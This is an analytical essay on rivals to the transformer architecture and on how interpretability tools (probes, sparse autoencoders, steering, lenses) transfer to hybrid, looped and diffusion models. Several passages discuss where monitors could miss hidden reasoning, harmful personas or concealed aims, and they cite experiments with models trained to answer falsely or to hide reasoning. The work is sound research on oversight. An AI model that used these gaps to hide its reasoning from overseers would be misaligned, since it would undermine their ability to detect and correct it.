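Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, objects to something else: training a model to predict every token or pixel. Most details of a video, such as the movement of leaves, are unpredictable and don't matter. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a summary of the missing part instead. An encoder $E$ turns the visible part $x$ into a vector, a predictor $P$ estimates the vector of the hidden part $y$, and training reduces the distance

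$$\left\lVert P(E(x),z)-\bar{E}(y)\right\rVert$$

where $z$ describes what is missing, such as its position or the action a robot just took. $\bar{E}$ is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. Without some such precaution, the network could reach a perfect score by giving every input the same vector.

LeCun has also argued that writing one token at a time must fail on long answers. If each token has a chance $e$ of going irretrievably wrong, an answer of $n$ tokens stays right with probability $(1-e)^n$. For $e=0.1\%$, that is 37% after 1,000 tokens and 0.005% after 10,000. But reasoning models often produce correct answers after more than 10,000 tokens, because they can correct most of their errors in later tokens.

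V-JEPA 2, released by Meta in 2025, has an encoder of about 1 billion parameters and was trained on more than a million hours of video. The closest thing to a matched comparison between predicting vectors and predicting tokens comes from VL-JEPA, a 1.6-billion-parameter model for images, video and text. Its developers trained a version of each kind with the same vision encoder and data, and the vector version did better with half as many trainable parameters. Nobody has shown a similar result for long reasoning or programming, where frontier models mostly compete.

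JEPA is also less of a departure from the transformer than its reputation suggests. The encoder and predictor in V-JEPA 2 use softmax attention in every layer, so they count as transformers even under the strict reading. If LeCun's approach prevailed, it would change what models learn to predict, but perhaps not the transformer blocks they are built from.

| Design | Largest size | Result against a matched transformer |
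|---|---|---|
| Dragon Hatchling | 1 billion parameters | About equal for the same parameters and data, with more arithmetic |
| Liquid AI | 40 billion parameters, about 1 billion in a matched test | About equal, with a much smaller cache |
| Joint-embedding models | 1.6 billion parameters | Better on images and video, but both versions contain transformer layers |

### The hardware lottery

The largest Dragon Hatchling model has less than 1/2,000 as many parameters as Kimi K3. The architecture may not be good enough to justify scaling up, or it may have been held back for reasons unrelated to its quality. In her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery", the computer scientist Sara Hooker wrote that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

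Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were poor at large matrix multiplications. Neural networks took over only around 2012, after graphics processors built for video games turned out to suit them. A 2012 Google experiment used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise things like cats. A year later, another group did the same with two ordinary processor cores and four graphics processors.

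Pathway's Dragon Hatchling (BDH) is an example of the hardware lottery. Its original form is a graph of sparsely connected neurons, which Kosowski and colleagues prove can express more than BDH-GPU, the version adapted for graphics processors, with a similar number of parameters. All their experiments still use BDH-GPU, because graphics processors are fast at multiplying dense matrices and slow at following scattered connections.

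The transformer now has several advantages of this kind. Programmers have spent years optimising its kernels, the low-level routines that carry out each operation on a chip. Serving programs such as vLLM are built around the KV cache. Nvidia's data-centre processors include a "Transformer Engine", and the start-up Etched has designed a chip that runs only transformers. The hardest advantage to copy may be the training recipes, the settings for learning rates, data and reinforcement learning that companies have found through expensive trial and error. A new design trained with a transformer's settings may do badly just because they don't suit it.

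But the early transformer did not suit its chips especially well either. The 2017 models trained on Nvidia P100 processors, which lacked the special matrix units of later generations. For five years, the usual software wrote the full table of attention scores to slow memory and then read it back. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, avoided this by working through the table in small tiles, and made training GPT-2 about three times as fast. Even then, it reached only 25% to 40% of the theoretical maximum speed of Nvidia's A100 processor. When FlashAttention came out, GPT-3 was two years old and the transformer was already the dominant architecture.

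This suggests that a new design doesn't need perfect hardware to get started, but it would still face a handicap that the transformer did not. The transformer only had to fit its chips better than recurrent networks did, and its rivals had not had the nine years and many billions of dollars of tuning that the transformer has now had. Jones has similarly said that a replacement has to be overwhelmingly better before an industry will give up tools it knows. The recurrent layers in Kimi K3 suggest an easier way to introduce a new design. Moonshot needed new kernels for one kind of layer and could leave the rest of the model and most of its software unchanged.

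### Does a better slope win?

Kaiser's criterion is a good way to separate a bad idea from a good idea with bad software. Training loss falls in a fairly regular way as computation grows. A challenger may start with a constant handicap, such as needing 50 times as much computation for the same result, but that doesn't matter in the long run if its loss falls faster as computation increases.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the two losses depend on computation $C$ like this:

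$$L_{\text{incumbent}}=C^{-0.05},\qquad L_{\text{challenger}}=\left(\frac{C}{50}\right)^{-0.06}$$

The first exponent is close to one that OpenAI researchers measured for transformers in 2020. Setting the losses equal gives $C^{0.01}=50^{0.06}$, so the curves cross at $C=50^6$, or about 16 billion units.

| Units of computation | Incumbent's loss | Challenger's loss | Challenger compared with incumbent |
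|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.501 | 0.552 | 10% higher |
| 100 million | 0.398 | 0.419 | 5% higher |
| 16 billion | 0.309 | 0.309 | Equal |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.246 | 0.235 | 4.5% lower |

The eventual winner looks worse in every experiment below 16 billion units of compute. How serious that is depends on the size of a unit. If a unit is one second on one graphics processor, at $3 an hour, reaching that threshold costs about $13 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. If it is an hour, the cost is $47 billion, which nobody would spend to find out whether the design wins.

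The alternative is to measure the slopes in small experiments and extend the lines. A careful company would do this, but small errors in the slopes greatly change where the curves cross. Suppose a team runs both designs at a million units, finds that the challenger's loss is 10% higher, and estimates that the slopes differ by 0.01. If the true difference is 0.012, the curves cross at 3 billion units, and if it is 0.008, they cross at about 170 billion. The team could easily be wrong by that much, because with a difference of 0.01, a hundredfold increase in computation changes the ratio of the two losses by less than 5%, and a poorly chosen learning rate could hide that. Real losses also level off at a minimum that nobody knows exactly, which makes the slopes even harder to estimate.

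A further reason for doubt comes from 2017, when Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured how models improved with more data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They found that better models shifted the learning curve but did not seem to change its slope. The gains reported in 2026 from recurrent layers, Attention Residuals and looping, all between 7% and 25%, look like shifts too. Kosowski and colleagues describe BDH's scaling as "Transformer-like", which on Kaiser's criterion would mean that BDH never catches up with the transformer if it starts behind.

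So a better slope would be enough for a replacement to win, but the changes that companies have adopted didn't have one. Those changes fitted into an existing model and either gave a modest gain immediately or made long texts cheaper to process. A completely new design can't be added to an existing model, so it probably does need the better slope. The first to see that slope would be those who can afford a series of training runs at increasing sizes, mostly the leading companies. They don't publish such results, so the rest of the world might learn of a successful replacement only when a product appeared.

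### Where researchers and money have gone

The most noticed hire of 2026 in this area was Noam Shazeer, another of the transformer's inventors. In 2024, Google had paid about $2.7 billion in a deal with the start-up Character.AI to bring back Shazeer and part of the company's team. On June 17, 2026, OpenAI told its staff that Shazeer was joining. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had wanted to hire Shazeer since the company began, and wrote that it "only took 10 years" (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). Shazeer's job there is to lead architecture research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*.

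Huxiu treats Shazeer's move to OpenAI as a sign that one of the transformer's creators is now looking for its successor. But Long Yue of the financial site Wallstreetcn reports in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”* that Shazeer will work both on new architectures and on developing the transformer further. His record suggests he will focus on the second. It includes early work on mixtures of experts and the idea of letting all attention heads share one set of keys and values. Both modify the transformer without replacing it, and DeepSeek V4 uses both.

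Jerry Tworek, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, once expected large-scale reinforcement learning to produce artificial general intelligence by 2025. He later decided that something more basic was missing and founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, a former leader of pretraining for Google's Gemini models. The Chinese outlet Synced describes their plans for a next-generation architecture in *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026).

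Tworek complains that models stop learning once they are released. They can use new information in the context, but they lose it when the context fills up or the conversation ends. Fine-tuning changes them permanently, but it takes a lot of data and can degrade what they learned earlier. Tworek wants an architecture with a built-in learning method that keeps working after release. Anil adds that transformers do too few steps of computation per token, and sees long chains of thought as a workaround that uses a lot of compute.

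Both aims matter for safety. Steven Byrnes raised continued learning as an objection to the white-box argument, and more steps per token would weaken chain-of-thought monitoring. Core Automation's founders think the next architecture does not have to discard the transformer entirely, and Anil holds that a theoretically better design has no practical value if it runs badly on real hardware.

Funding for proposed replacements is large for research but small for the industry. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026, and the chipmaker AMD led a $250 million investment in Liquid AI in 2024. By comparison, OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, according to Huxiu, citing the Financial Times. Investors are evidently willing to pay for a small chance of a replacement, but nearly all the money still goes to companies that sell transformers or something close to them.

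### Architectures found by machines

AI systems might find a better design sooner than people do, and researchers have been automating the search for years. Primer, a transformer variant from 2021, came from an evolutionary search at Google that Shazeer worked on. The search program altered the low-level operations of a transformer, trained the resulting models and kept the best. Most of Primer's gain came from two small changes: squaring the output of an activation function and adding a short convolution to attention. At 500 million parameters, Primer needed about a quarter as much training compute as one older design.

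Liquid AI used a similar method for LFM2. Its earlier search had judged designs by loss and cache size, which the company concluded were the wrong measures. For LFM2, it replaced them with dozens of capability tests and with speed and memory use measured on a phone processor. The resulting design combines plain convolutions with a few attention layers.

Language models can now also propose designs. In 2025, Yixiu Liu and colleagues reported in "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery" that their system ran 1,773 experiments, inventing, coding and testing variants of linear attention without human help. It found 106 variants that the team considered better than the best human designs. The models were small, the improvements were slight, and all the variants belonged to a family that people had already invented.

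These searches have produced refinements and hybrids but no replacement for the transformer, as one would expect from a program that starts with known parts and keeps whatever does best in a short test. Such a program would discard the challenger in the example above at every size it had enough compute to test. More capable AI researchers might reason about why a design should scale well instead of only ranking small runs, but they would still need expensive experiments to confirm it.

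Automation could have an earlier effect on the hardware lottery. A challenger is at a disadvantage because nobody has written good kernels for it, and AI systems are becoming good at writing kernels. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made an important kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster. If a start-up can get in a week the kind of optimization that took years for FlashAttention and its successors, part of the constant handicap disappears. But the same tools also improve the transformer's kernels. AlphaEvolve made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster.

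## How interpretability and steering tools have fared on changed architectures

A new architecture can cause three problems for interpretability researchers. They lose trained artefacts, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, although this happens with every new model. They have to adapt some methods, which takes time and can go wrong. A few methods stop working because the component they were used to study is gone. For example, researchers can't plot softmax weights for a layer that has no softmax. Researchers have now tried most of the white-box toolkit on at least one changed architecture, which shows roughly how large each problem has been.

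### Early tests on Mamba

The state-space model Mamba appeared in December 2023. Four months later, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three tools on it and on RWKV, a recurrent network that uses a form of linear attention. (Belrose had made the white-box argument for optimism about alignment the year before.)

The first tool was steering. For each of seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a "survival instinct", they collected pairs of answers that did and did not show the behaviour. The steering vector for layer $\ell$ is the difference between the average activations:

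$$v_\ell=\mathbb{E}[h_\ell\mid\text{behaviour}]-\mathbb{E}[h_\ell\mid\text{no behaviour}]$$

Adding this vector to a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points. The largest change was 20 points for BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Sycophancy changed little in either model.

A recurrent network also has a memory that can be steered. Paulo and colleagues applied the same subtraction to this memory and called the method state steering. In RWKV, adding a "French minus English" vector to the memory once, just before the answer, made the model tell a story about dogs in French. Steering the activations and the memory together had slightly more effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of the two effects.

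The tuned lens also worked on Mamba and RWKV, and its predictions improved steadily from layer to layer, as they do in a transformer. Paulo and colleagues had expected this because the method depends on residual connections, which both architectures share with transformers.

The test of probes is the most directly relevant to safety. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba to give wrong answers when the prompt mentioned "Bob" and right answers when it mentioned "Alice". They trained probes only on easy Alice questions. On hard Bob questions, where the model's answer was false, the probes could still identify the true one. The probes scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and they worked much the same way on BTLM.

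In the same month, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared Mamba with Pythia, a transformer of the same size. They gave Mamba prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", replaced the name with Pelé's, and then restored one activation at a time from the original run. If $p$ is the probability of "basketball" in the original run, $p^*$ its probability after the change of name, and $p^*_h$ its probability once activation $h$ is restored, the effect of $h$ is

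$$\frac{p^*_h-p^*}{p-p^*}$$

A value of 1 means that this activation alone brings the fact back. Across 400 facts, the effect was strong in the early and middle layers at the end of the name and in the late layers at the end of the prompt. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in transformers.

They also edited facts. The method they used, ROME, treats a weight matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value for each key, and makes the smallest kind of change to it, a matrix $\Delta$ of rank one, so that

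$$(W+\Delta)\,k_*\approx v_*$$

where $k_*$ stands for, say, Emmanuel Macron and $v_*$ leads the model to name England as the country he is president of. In a transformer, ROME edits a feed-forward layer. Mamba has no feed-forward layers, so Sen Sharma and colleagues tried each of the three large matrices in its block on 2,000 facts. All three could be edited successfully over a range of early and middle layers.

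The editing method therefore carried over better than the knowledge of where to apply it. In Pythia, feed-forward layers matter at the end of the name but not at the end of the prompt, and no part of Mamba has that specialised role. Methods that block information flow between two chosen tokens were also harder to transfer, because in a transformer they cut an attention link.

### Probes and dictionaries have to be remade anyway

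In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the loss of a trained dictionary is due to architecture. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, two small models trained on the same text. They then ran a million tokens through both models and, for each Pythia feature, looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely.

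| Comparison with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second autoencoder trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Features matched only 0.02 less well between the two architectures than between separate training runs of the same architecture. Comparing individual neurons instead showed almost no similarity between the two models, so the result depends on having a tool that ignores the details of the layers.

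These models were tiny, though, and the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single word, punctuation mark or digit. More complex features matched less well, and a feature for deception, if one exists, would presumably be complex.

Alibaba's Qwen team has since applied the same method to its own, far larger hybrids. In May 2026 it released *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of sparse autoencoders for seven of its models. Four are Qwen3.5 hybrids, the largest with 35 billion parameters, and three are ordinary Qwen3 transformers. The team used the same training procedure for all seven and covered every layer, including the linear-attention ones. It singles out only two models as troublesome, both of them transformers, because they most often produced extremely large activations that it had to filter out.

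Both worked examples of steering in *Qwen-Scope* use Qwen3, however. In one, turning down a Chinese-language feature stopped a model from switching to Chinese in an English answer. So *Qwen-Scope* is good evidence that researchers can train dictionaries on a large hybrid, but weaker evidence that the features are equally useful there.

Changing the architecture adds little to the loss of probes between models, because probes already fail to transfer directly between Llama and Mistral, which are both transformers. A laboratory that retrains its probes for each release would do the same for a hybrid.

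### Circuits in hybrid models

Circuit analysis is harder because researchers have to work out which layers do what. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, an early study of hybrids, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off the attention layers in RecurrentGemma and Jamba, and the models could no longer retrieve anything from their context. Keeping 15% of the attention heads preserved nearly perfect retrieval. They concluded that retrieval depends exclusively on attention.

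Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that the recurrent layers also play a part in retrieving information from the prompt. They gave Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.0 a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. To find where the answer first appears, they decoded the model's intermediate state after each layer, which amounts to using the logit lens. The right word rarely ranked first among all possible tokens, so they ranked only the eight listed values. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the answer emerged abruptly at one softmax attention layer about 60% of the way through the model.

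Zeng and colleagues then ran the model on a prompt that asked about "banana", recorded the output of the three linear-attention layers just before that softmax layer at the prompt's last token, and inserted it into a run on a prompt that asked about "ginger". The model gave the value for "banana" in 99% of cases. Copying the recurrent memory of those three layers had the same effect, while copying the memory of two other linear-attention blocks had none. The linear-attention layers evidently determine which item's value the softmax layer retrieves.

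Deleting the output of the same three layers left the model's accuracy at 100%, because later softmax layers made up for the loss. A researcher relying on deletion would have concluded that these layers didn't matter, and one who changed a single layer at a time would also have missed them. This kind of redundancy also complicates circuit analysis in ordinary transformers.

The mechanism seems fairly general. Zeng and colleagues cut the corresponding layers out of a Granite model, which uses Mamba-2, and inserted those from Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet, with fitted linear maps to translate between the two. Granite's accuracy rose from zero to 94% without any change to either model's weights. Researchers who find a circuit in one hybrid may therefore learn a good deal about another.

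The controlling layers are harder to find in larger models. In models with up to 9 billion parameters, one group of linear-attention layers controls all the softmax layers that matter. In the 27-billion-parameter model, no single group could redirect the answer, and Zeng and colleagues had to transplant five groups together to redirect it in 98% of cases. In the 35-billion-parameter model, transplanting three groups worked in 75% of cases.

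Steering works in hybrids as well. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested function vectors, which are directions that represent a task the model has picked up from examples. In both hybrids tested, steering worked mainly through the attention layers.

### Attention patterns without attention

Plotting attention patterns is the clearest case of a method that has nothing to analyze once softmax attention is removed. Researchers can still plot the patterns in a hybrid's softmax layers, as Zeng and colleagues did, but those plots don't cover the other layers.

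In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1, which have both a KV cache and a recurrent memory. After a model had processed a text, the researchers erased one of the two memories and had the model answer from the other. With only the KV cache, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at exact retrieval but answered in the right language 1% of the time. With only the recurrent memory, they answered in the right language 70% to 80% of the time but could retrieve nothing exactly. The persona they had been given also survived mainly in the recurrent memory. When the researchers combined the cache from one text with the recurrent memory from another, the answer's content came from the first text and its language from the second.

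This matters for safety because a monitor might look for a harmful persona. An attention map of a hybrid would show which passage the model had looked up but little about the persona it had adopted. A probe on the residual stream should do better, since the recurrent layers add their outputs there. However, Afendulev and colleagues worked with the memories and did not use probes.

Researchers can recover an implied attention pattern from Mamba, as they can from Kimi K3's recurrent layers. Wang, Ge and colleagues credit Ali and colleagues with showing this for Mamba in 2024. Sen Sharma and colleagues traced how facts flow through Mamba by adapting attention knockout, a method that normally deletes chosen attention links.

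An implied attention pattern can partly replace the one a transformer provides, but it can mislead anyone who reads it by the same rules. Wang and colleagues found that Mamba often stores a token's information one position late, because a short convolution mixes neighbouring tokens before the memory is updated. In "The dogs that Maria saw in the park", for example, a large weight on "saw" might reflect information about "Maria". Despite this difference, they found that Mamba's version of the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, has much the same structure as a transformer's.

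### Reading a model between loops

Looped models keep their softmax attention, so the question is whether the vectors are readable after each pass. Researchers usually test this on Huginn, an open model that repeats four blocks, and two studies of it seem to disagree.

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran Huginn for 16 loops on short arithmetic problems. They decoded the vector after every block with the ordinary logit lens and with the coda lens, which first passes the vector through the model's two closing blocks. After the fourth repeated block, the logit lens produced words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens produced digits. After the first repeated block, the logit lens produced digits and the coda lens produced words such as "answer" and "clarification".

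They then used the better lens for each block to look for signs of step-by-step work. In a problem such as 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result, 6, should become prominent before the final 7. In the 67 correctly solved problems they examined, both results rose quickly together, with the final one usually ahead. They found little evidence of readable reasoning, but there may have been little to find, since Huginn solved only 19% of these problems and never reached 5% on GSM8K without writing out its steps.

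Cui and Ye (2026) had more success in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*. They decoded Huginn through its closing blocks at the end of each loop, where Lu and colleagues had found that the coda lens works. Because Huginn was trained with a varying number of loops, this decoding gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. They tracked the answer probabilities over 30 loops for 260 four-option questions.

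When given a question about how starfish are classified, Huginn first spread its probability over all the options, then shifted it to "fish", and finally to "echinoderm". Its answer changed like this in 32% of cases. In 72% of these reversals, the initial answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and in 52% the final answer was correct. Huginn also took longer to reach a stable answer when the wrong options were plausible.

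The two studies are compatible because Cui and Ye could see which answer was ahead after each loop, while Lu and colleagues looked for the intermediate results that led to an answer. Those intermediate results would be more useful to a monitor. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) suggests that they become harder to read as tasks get more difficult. In small looped transformers, the logit lens recovered the correct intermediate values throughout the easier tasks. On some harder tasks, it found them only near the final loops, although the models still got the answers right.

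### What failed in looped models, and how researchers fixed it

The most thorough test of a looped model is by Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. The Jacobian lens, which other researchers had introduced in July 2026, measures how a small change to the vector at one layer changes the vector at a later one, on average over many prompts:

$$J_v=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right]$$

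Here $h_v$ is the vector at layer $v$ and $h_t$ is the vector at the later target layer. Multiplying $h_v$ by this matrix and applying the unembedding gives words that $h_v$ makes the model more likely to output.

Wang and Reid first treated Ouro, which runs 48 blocks four times, as a single stack of 192 layers, with the final output as the lens's target. For the first three loops the lens returned mostly punctuation, even though the content was there. Ouro is trained so that the vector at the end of each loop can be read as a prediction. The next loop then re-encodes that vector, so a linear map can't track a concept from one loop to the next. Using a separate lens for each loop solved the problem. For a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the first loop's lens returned words like "footwear", and the second's returned "Italy", which the prompt never mentions.

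Steering needed a similar change. Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another partway through a model's reasoning and counted how often the answer changed to match. This worked in 42% of trials on the comparison model, Qwen3.6-27B. On Ouro it worked in 38% when they replaced the concept in all of the last three loops, but in only 21% when they replaced it in the second loop alone, because the later loops recomputed the original concept. On Huginn it worked in 13%, although Huginn answered only 44% of the questions correctly without any replacement. Replacing the concept in Huginn had an effect only within about the last two loops.

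Wang and Reid call their comparison model, Qwen3.6-27B, a standard transformer. But it may be a hybrid, since Qwen3.5-27B is one and has the same number of layers.

Some of the failures would be easy to overlook. When a block runs several times, ordinary software for recording activations keeps only the last loop's values and gives no error message. Deleting a single concept can also hide a loop's importance. In Ouro's second loop, this left all 42 test answers unchanged, while deleting the ten directions that best described the loop's state left only 6 unchanged. A safety team that reused its transformer tools without checking them could think it had examined a model when it had missed most of the computation.

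Looping also makes some interpretability work easier. In Huginn, lenses fitted separately to different loops were almost identical, so researchers need to fit only one. Blayney and colleagues, whose work Wang and Reid cite, have used ordinary linear probes and attention patterns to follow looped models from one loop to the next.

### Latent reasoning and diffusion

Lenses have worked reasonably well so far on models that reason in vectors. Hao and colleagues could read intermediate results from Coconut's vectors, and later researchers did the same with its successor, CODI, where replacing a vector also changed the answer as expected. How clear the results are depends on the details of the design. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) describes a test on puzzles that require following a chain of connections. Transplanting vectors between puzzles revealed a fairly clear step-by-step search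 in one variant, Bottleneck-latent, but a much less clear pattern in another, Full-latent.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Google DeepMind's audit of its text-diffusion model, is probably the best example of how to adapt a tool. Between passes, DiffusionGemma carries forward a draft of the text and, for each position, a vector that blends the embeddings of all the tokens it is considering. When the researchers removed all tokens from the blend except those with a probability above 3%, the model's benchmark scores did not fall, so the few remaining tokens carry nearly all the information that matters. Over 85% of these tokens were guesses at the word for that position or a nearby one, or words with similar meanings.

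If these tokens count as readable, DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is 23,571, compared with 21,235 for the ordinary Gemma 4 model. If they don't, DiffusionGemma's depth is 608,016. Google's researchers admit that the argument for counting them as readable is "not airtight".

Researchers asked DiffusionGemma for a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the next terms, and only then replaced it. The finished text would not show this step, so a monitor would need to see the drafts to follow the calculation.

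The tools worked less well within a single pass. The researchers "struggled" to get the logit lens to work on the middle layers and don't know why. They suggest trying the tuned lens and activation patching between passes. They warn that the good results depend on this model's design, which keeps its vectors close to the embeddings of real words. They add that a lot of reinforcement learning could make a similar model opaque.

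### Which tools work on which architectures

In the table, "works" means a method gave sensible results at least once with little change. "Adapted" means researchers had to modify the method first. "Untested" means only that none of these studies tried the combination.

| Tool | Compressed attention | Hybrid | Recurrent depth | Latent reasoning | Diffusion | Non-transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
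| Linear probes | Untested | Untested | Works | Works | Untested | Works |
| Sparse autoencoders | Untested | Works | Untested | Untested | Untested | Works |
| Steering vectors | Untested | Works | Adapted | Untested | Untested | Works |
| Lenses | Untested | Adapted | Adapted | Works | Adapted between passes, failed within them | Works |
| Activation patching | Untested | Works | Adapted | Works | Untested | Works |
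| Attention patterns | Untested | Works in softmax layers only | Works | Untested | Untested | Adapted |
| Fact editing | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Adapted |

The column for compressed attention is the least certain. DeepSeek V4's weights are public, and someone may well have tried these tools on them.

The non-transformer column is the fullest, even though it covers the largest departure from the transformer. Mamba has been available longer than most of the other designs, and it keeps the additive residual stream and predicts a single next token at a time, both of which suit the lenses.

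### How long the transfer takes

| Model | Release | First clear success | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | December 2023 | Steering, lenses, probes and fact editing, April 2024 | 4 months |
| Huginn | February 2025 | Answers decoded after each loop, February 2026 | 12 months |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | Sparse autoencoders, May 2026 | 3 months |
| DiffusionGemma | June 2026 | Readable vectors between passes, June 2026 | Under 1 month |

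The delay for Huginn depends on what counts as a success. Its developers used the logit lens in the paper that introduced it, and Lu and colleagues reported mixed results five months later. For Qwen3.5, the experiments on its two memories came after seven months and the circuit analysis after nine.

The two shortest delays were at companies studying their own models. Google's interpretability researchers worked alongside the team that built DiffusionGemma. Outsiders took between four months and a year, and they can't start on a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra.

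Frontier releases come faster than that. DeepSeek began phasing out V4-Pro less than five months after its release, and OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Sol in under seven weeks. If every release brought a new architecture, outside researchers would always be studying a model that companies had already replaced.

But most releases keep the previous design, and new designs have usually appeared in small open models first. Huginn came out 19 months before Astra, and Cui and Ye published their results seven months before Astra. Moonshot published Kimi Linear about nine months before Kimi K3. So far, researchers have had time to adapt at least some of their tools before a design reached the frontier. They would not have that time if a company developed an architecture in secret.

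These delays also measure only the time to a first result. Nobody has shown how long a tool takes to become dependable enough for a company to base a decision on it.

### Do tests on small models provide any assurance?

A sceptic could say that these results show only that the tools run. The largest model with a published circuit here has 35 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 80 times as many. The experiments use tasks such as recalling a word from a list or naming a country. A company deciding whether to release a frontier model wants to know whether the model is concealing harmful aims, and no experiment on Mamba or Huginn comes close to answering that.

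The results support this objection. Zeng and colleagues found that the retrieval circuit was more spread out in larger Qwen3.5 models, so a method that worked at 9 billion parameters failed at 27 billion until they changed it. If a task this simple becomes harder to trace between those sizes, a complicated one could be much harder to trace at 2.8 trillion parameters.

A counterargument is that ordinary transformers have the same limits. Steering barely changed sycophancy in either BTLM, a transformer, or Mamba. The Jacobian lens measures what influences a model's next output, so it can't detect information that the model is only storing, whether or not the model is looped. When Wang and Reid asked models to remember lists of words, the lens recovered an average of 2.4 words from Ouro and 1.8 from Huginn, which are looped, and 0.7 from Qwen3.6, which is not. The lens could miss a plan stored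 for later use in any of the three.

I would give the reply more weight when judging how much a change of architecture weakens interpretability and steering tools. That means comparing a tool's performance on the new design with its performance on a transformer, and the difference has mostly been small or fixable. The difference would matter more if the tools became good enough on transformers for companies to rely on them.

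The reply is less convincing about experience. Researchers have spent years learning how their methods mislead them on transformers, and a new design adds errors nobody has seen before, such as the missing loops in Ouro's recordings. Testing the tools on large models with known faults would be a good way to find such errors. Paulo and colleagues did this on a small scale with their Alice and Bob questions. The DiffusionGemma researchers suggest a harder version, fine-tuning the model to reason strategically between passes and keep that reasoning out of its answer. Running the same test on Gemma 4, with the hidden reasoning in its activations, would show how much of the difficulty comes from the architecture.

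## Forecasts of a change before transformative AI

The best-known forecast of the transformer's future is a bet between Jonathan Frankle, former chief scientist of the start-up MosaicML, and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still holds the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on January 1, 2027. Rush wins if some other kind of model does.

### The wager between Frankle and Rush

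Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, interviewed Rush that October, when the bet had about 1,500 days left. S4, a state-space model from which Mamba descends, had impressed Rush, who hoped that a small laboratory could still invent something radically new. For a talk, Rush had also reviewed five years of changes to transformers and concluded that none were important. The transformer's speed also made Rush suspicious, since it would be quite a coincidence if the architecture that runs fastest on today's hardware were also the smartest.

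Even so, Rush told Potts, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." A company that trains a very large model has to plan years ahead, so it avoids major changes even if a better design exists. Chipmakers may then build the transformer into their hardware, which would make alternatives even harder to explore.

In Latent Space's *MPT-7B and The Beginning of Context=Infinity*, a 2023 interview, Frankle pointed out that convolutional networks were still in use and that recurrent networks had lasted for decades. In a later interview, summarised by TubeGraph, Frankle said it took about a generation to get from LSTMs, the recurrent networks that led before 2017, to the transformer. Frankle called it "ahistorical" to expect something to overtake the transformer suddenly, but allowed that LSTMs might have done as well if people had scaled them up. That concession doesn't weaken Frankle's side of the bet,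 because if effort matters more than design, the transformer should stay ahead, as it gets nearly all the effort.

Rush's point about long planning has held up less well. Moonshot's recurrent layers went from a research paper to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in about nine months, and DeepSeek began replacing V4-Pro's design within five months. Both companies could move quickly because they were replacing parts within a familiar structure, which is the kind of change the bet's wording is least clear about.

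Frankle's colleague Abhinav Venigalla remarked in 2023 that the bet depended on what counts as attention. Frankle replied, half joking, that even a plain feed-forward network is a transformer with very simple attention. Rush has also defined transformers fairly broadly. According to a trader on Manifold, which has a market simulating the wager, Rush said that a mixture-of-experts model counts as long as the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids such as Jamba and was told that they would count if the added parts weren't breakthroughs in their own right. Kimi K3 would be a hard case under that rule, since its recurrent layers outnumber its softmax layers almost three to one. Rush told Potts that the two of them would also have to discuss a diffusion model made of attention blocks.

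Frankle will almost certainly win the bet anyway. The leading open models all keep some softmax attention, and looping, which OpenAI reportedly uses in GPT-6 Astra, doesn't remove attention. A closed model might use a different architecture, but nobody outside the companies could then show that Rush had won. Rush's hunch about state-space models was partly right, because Nvidia's Nemotron 3 hybrids use Mamba-2 state-space layers.

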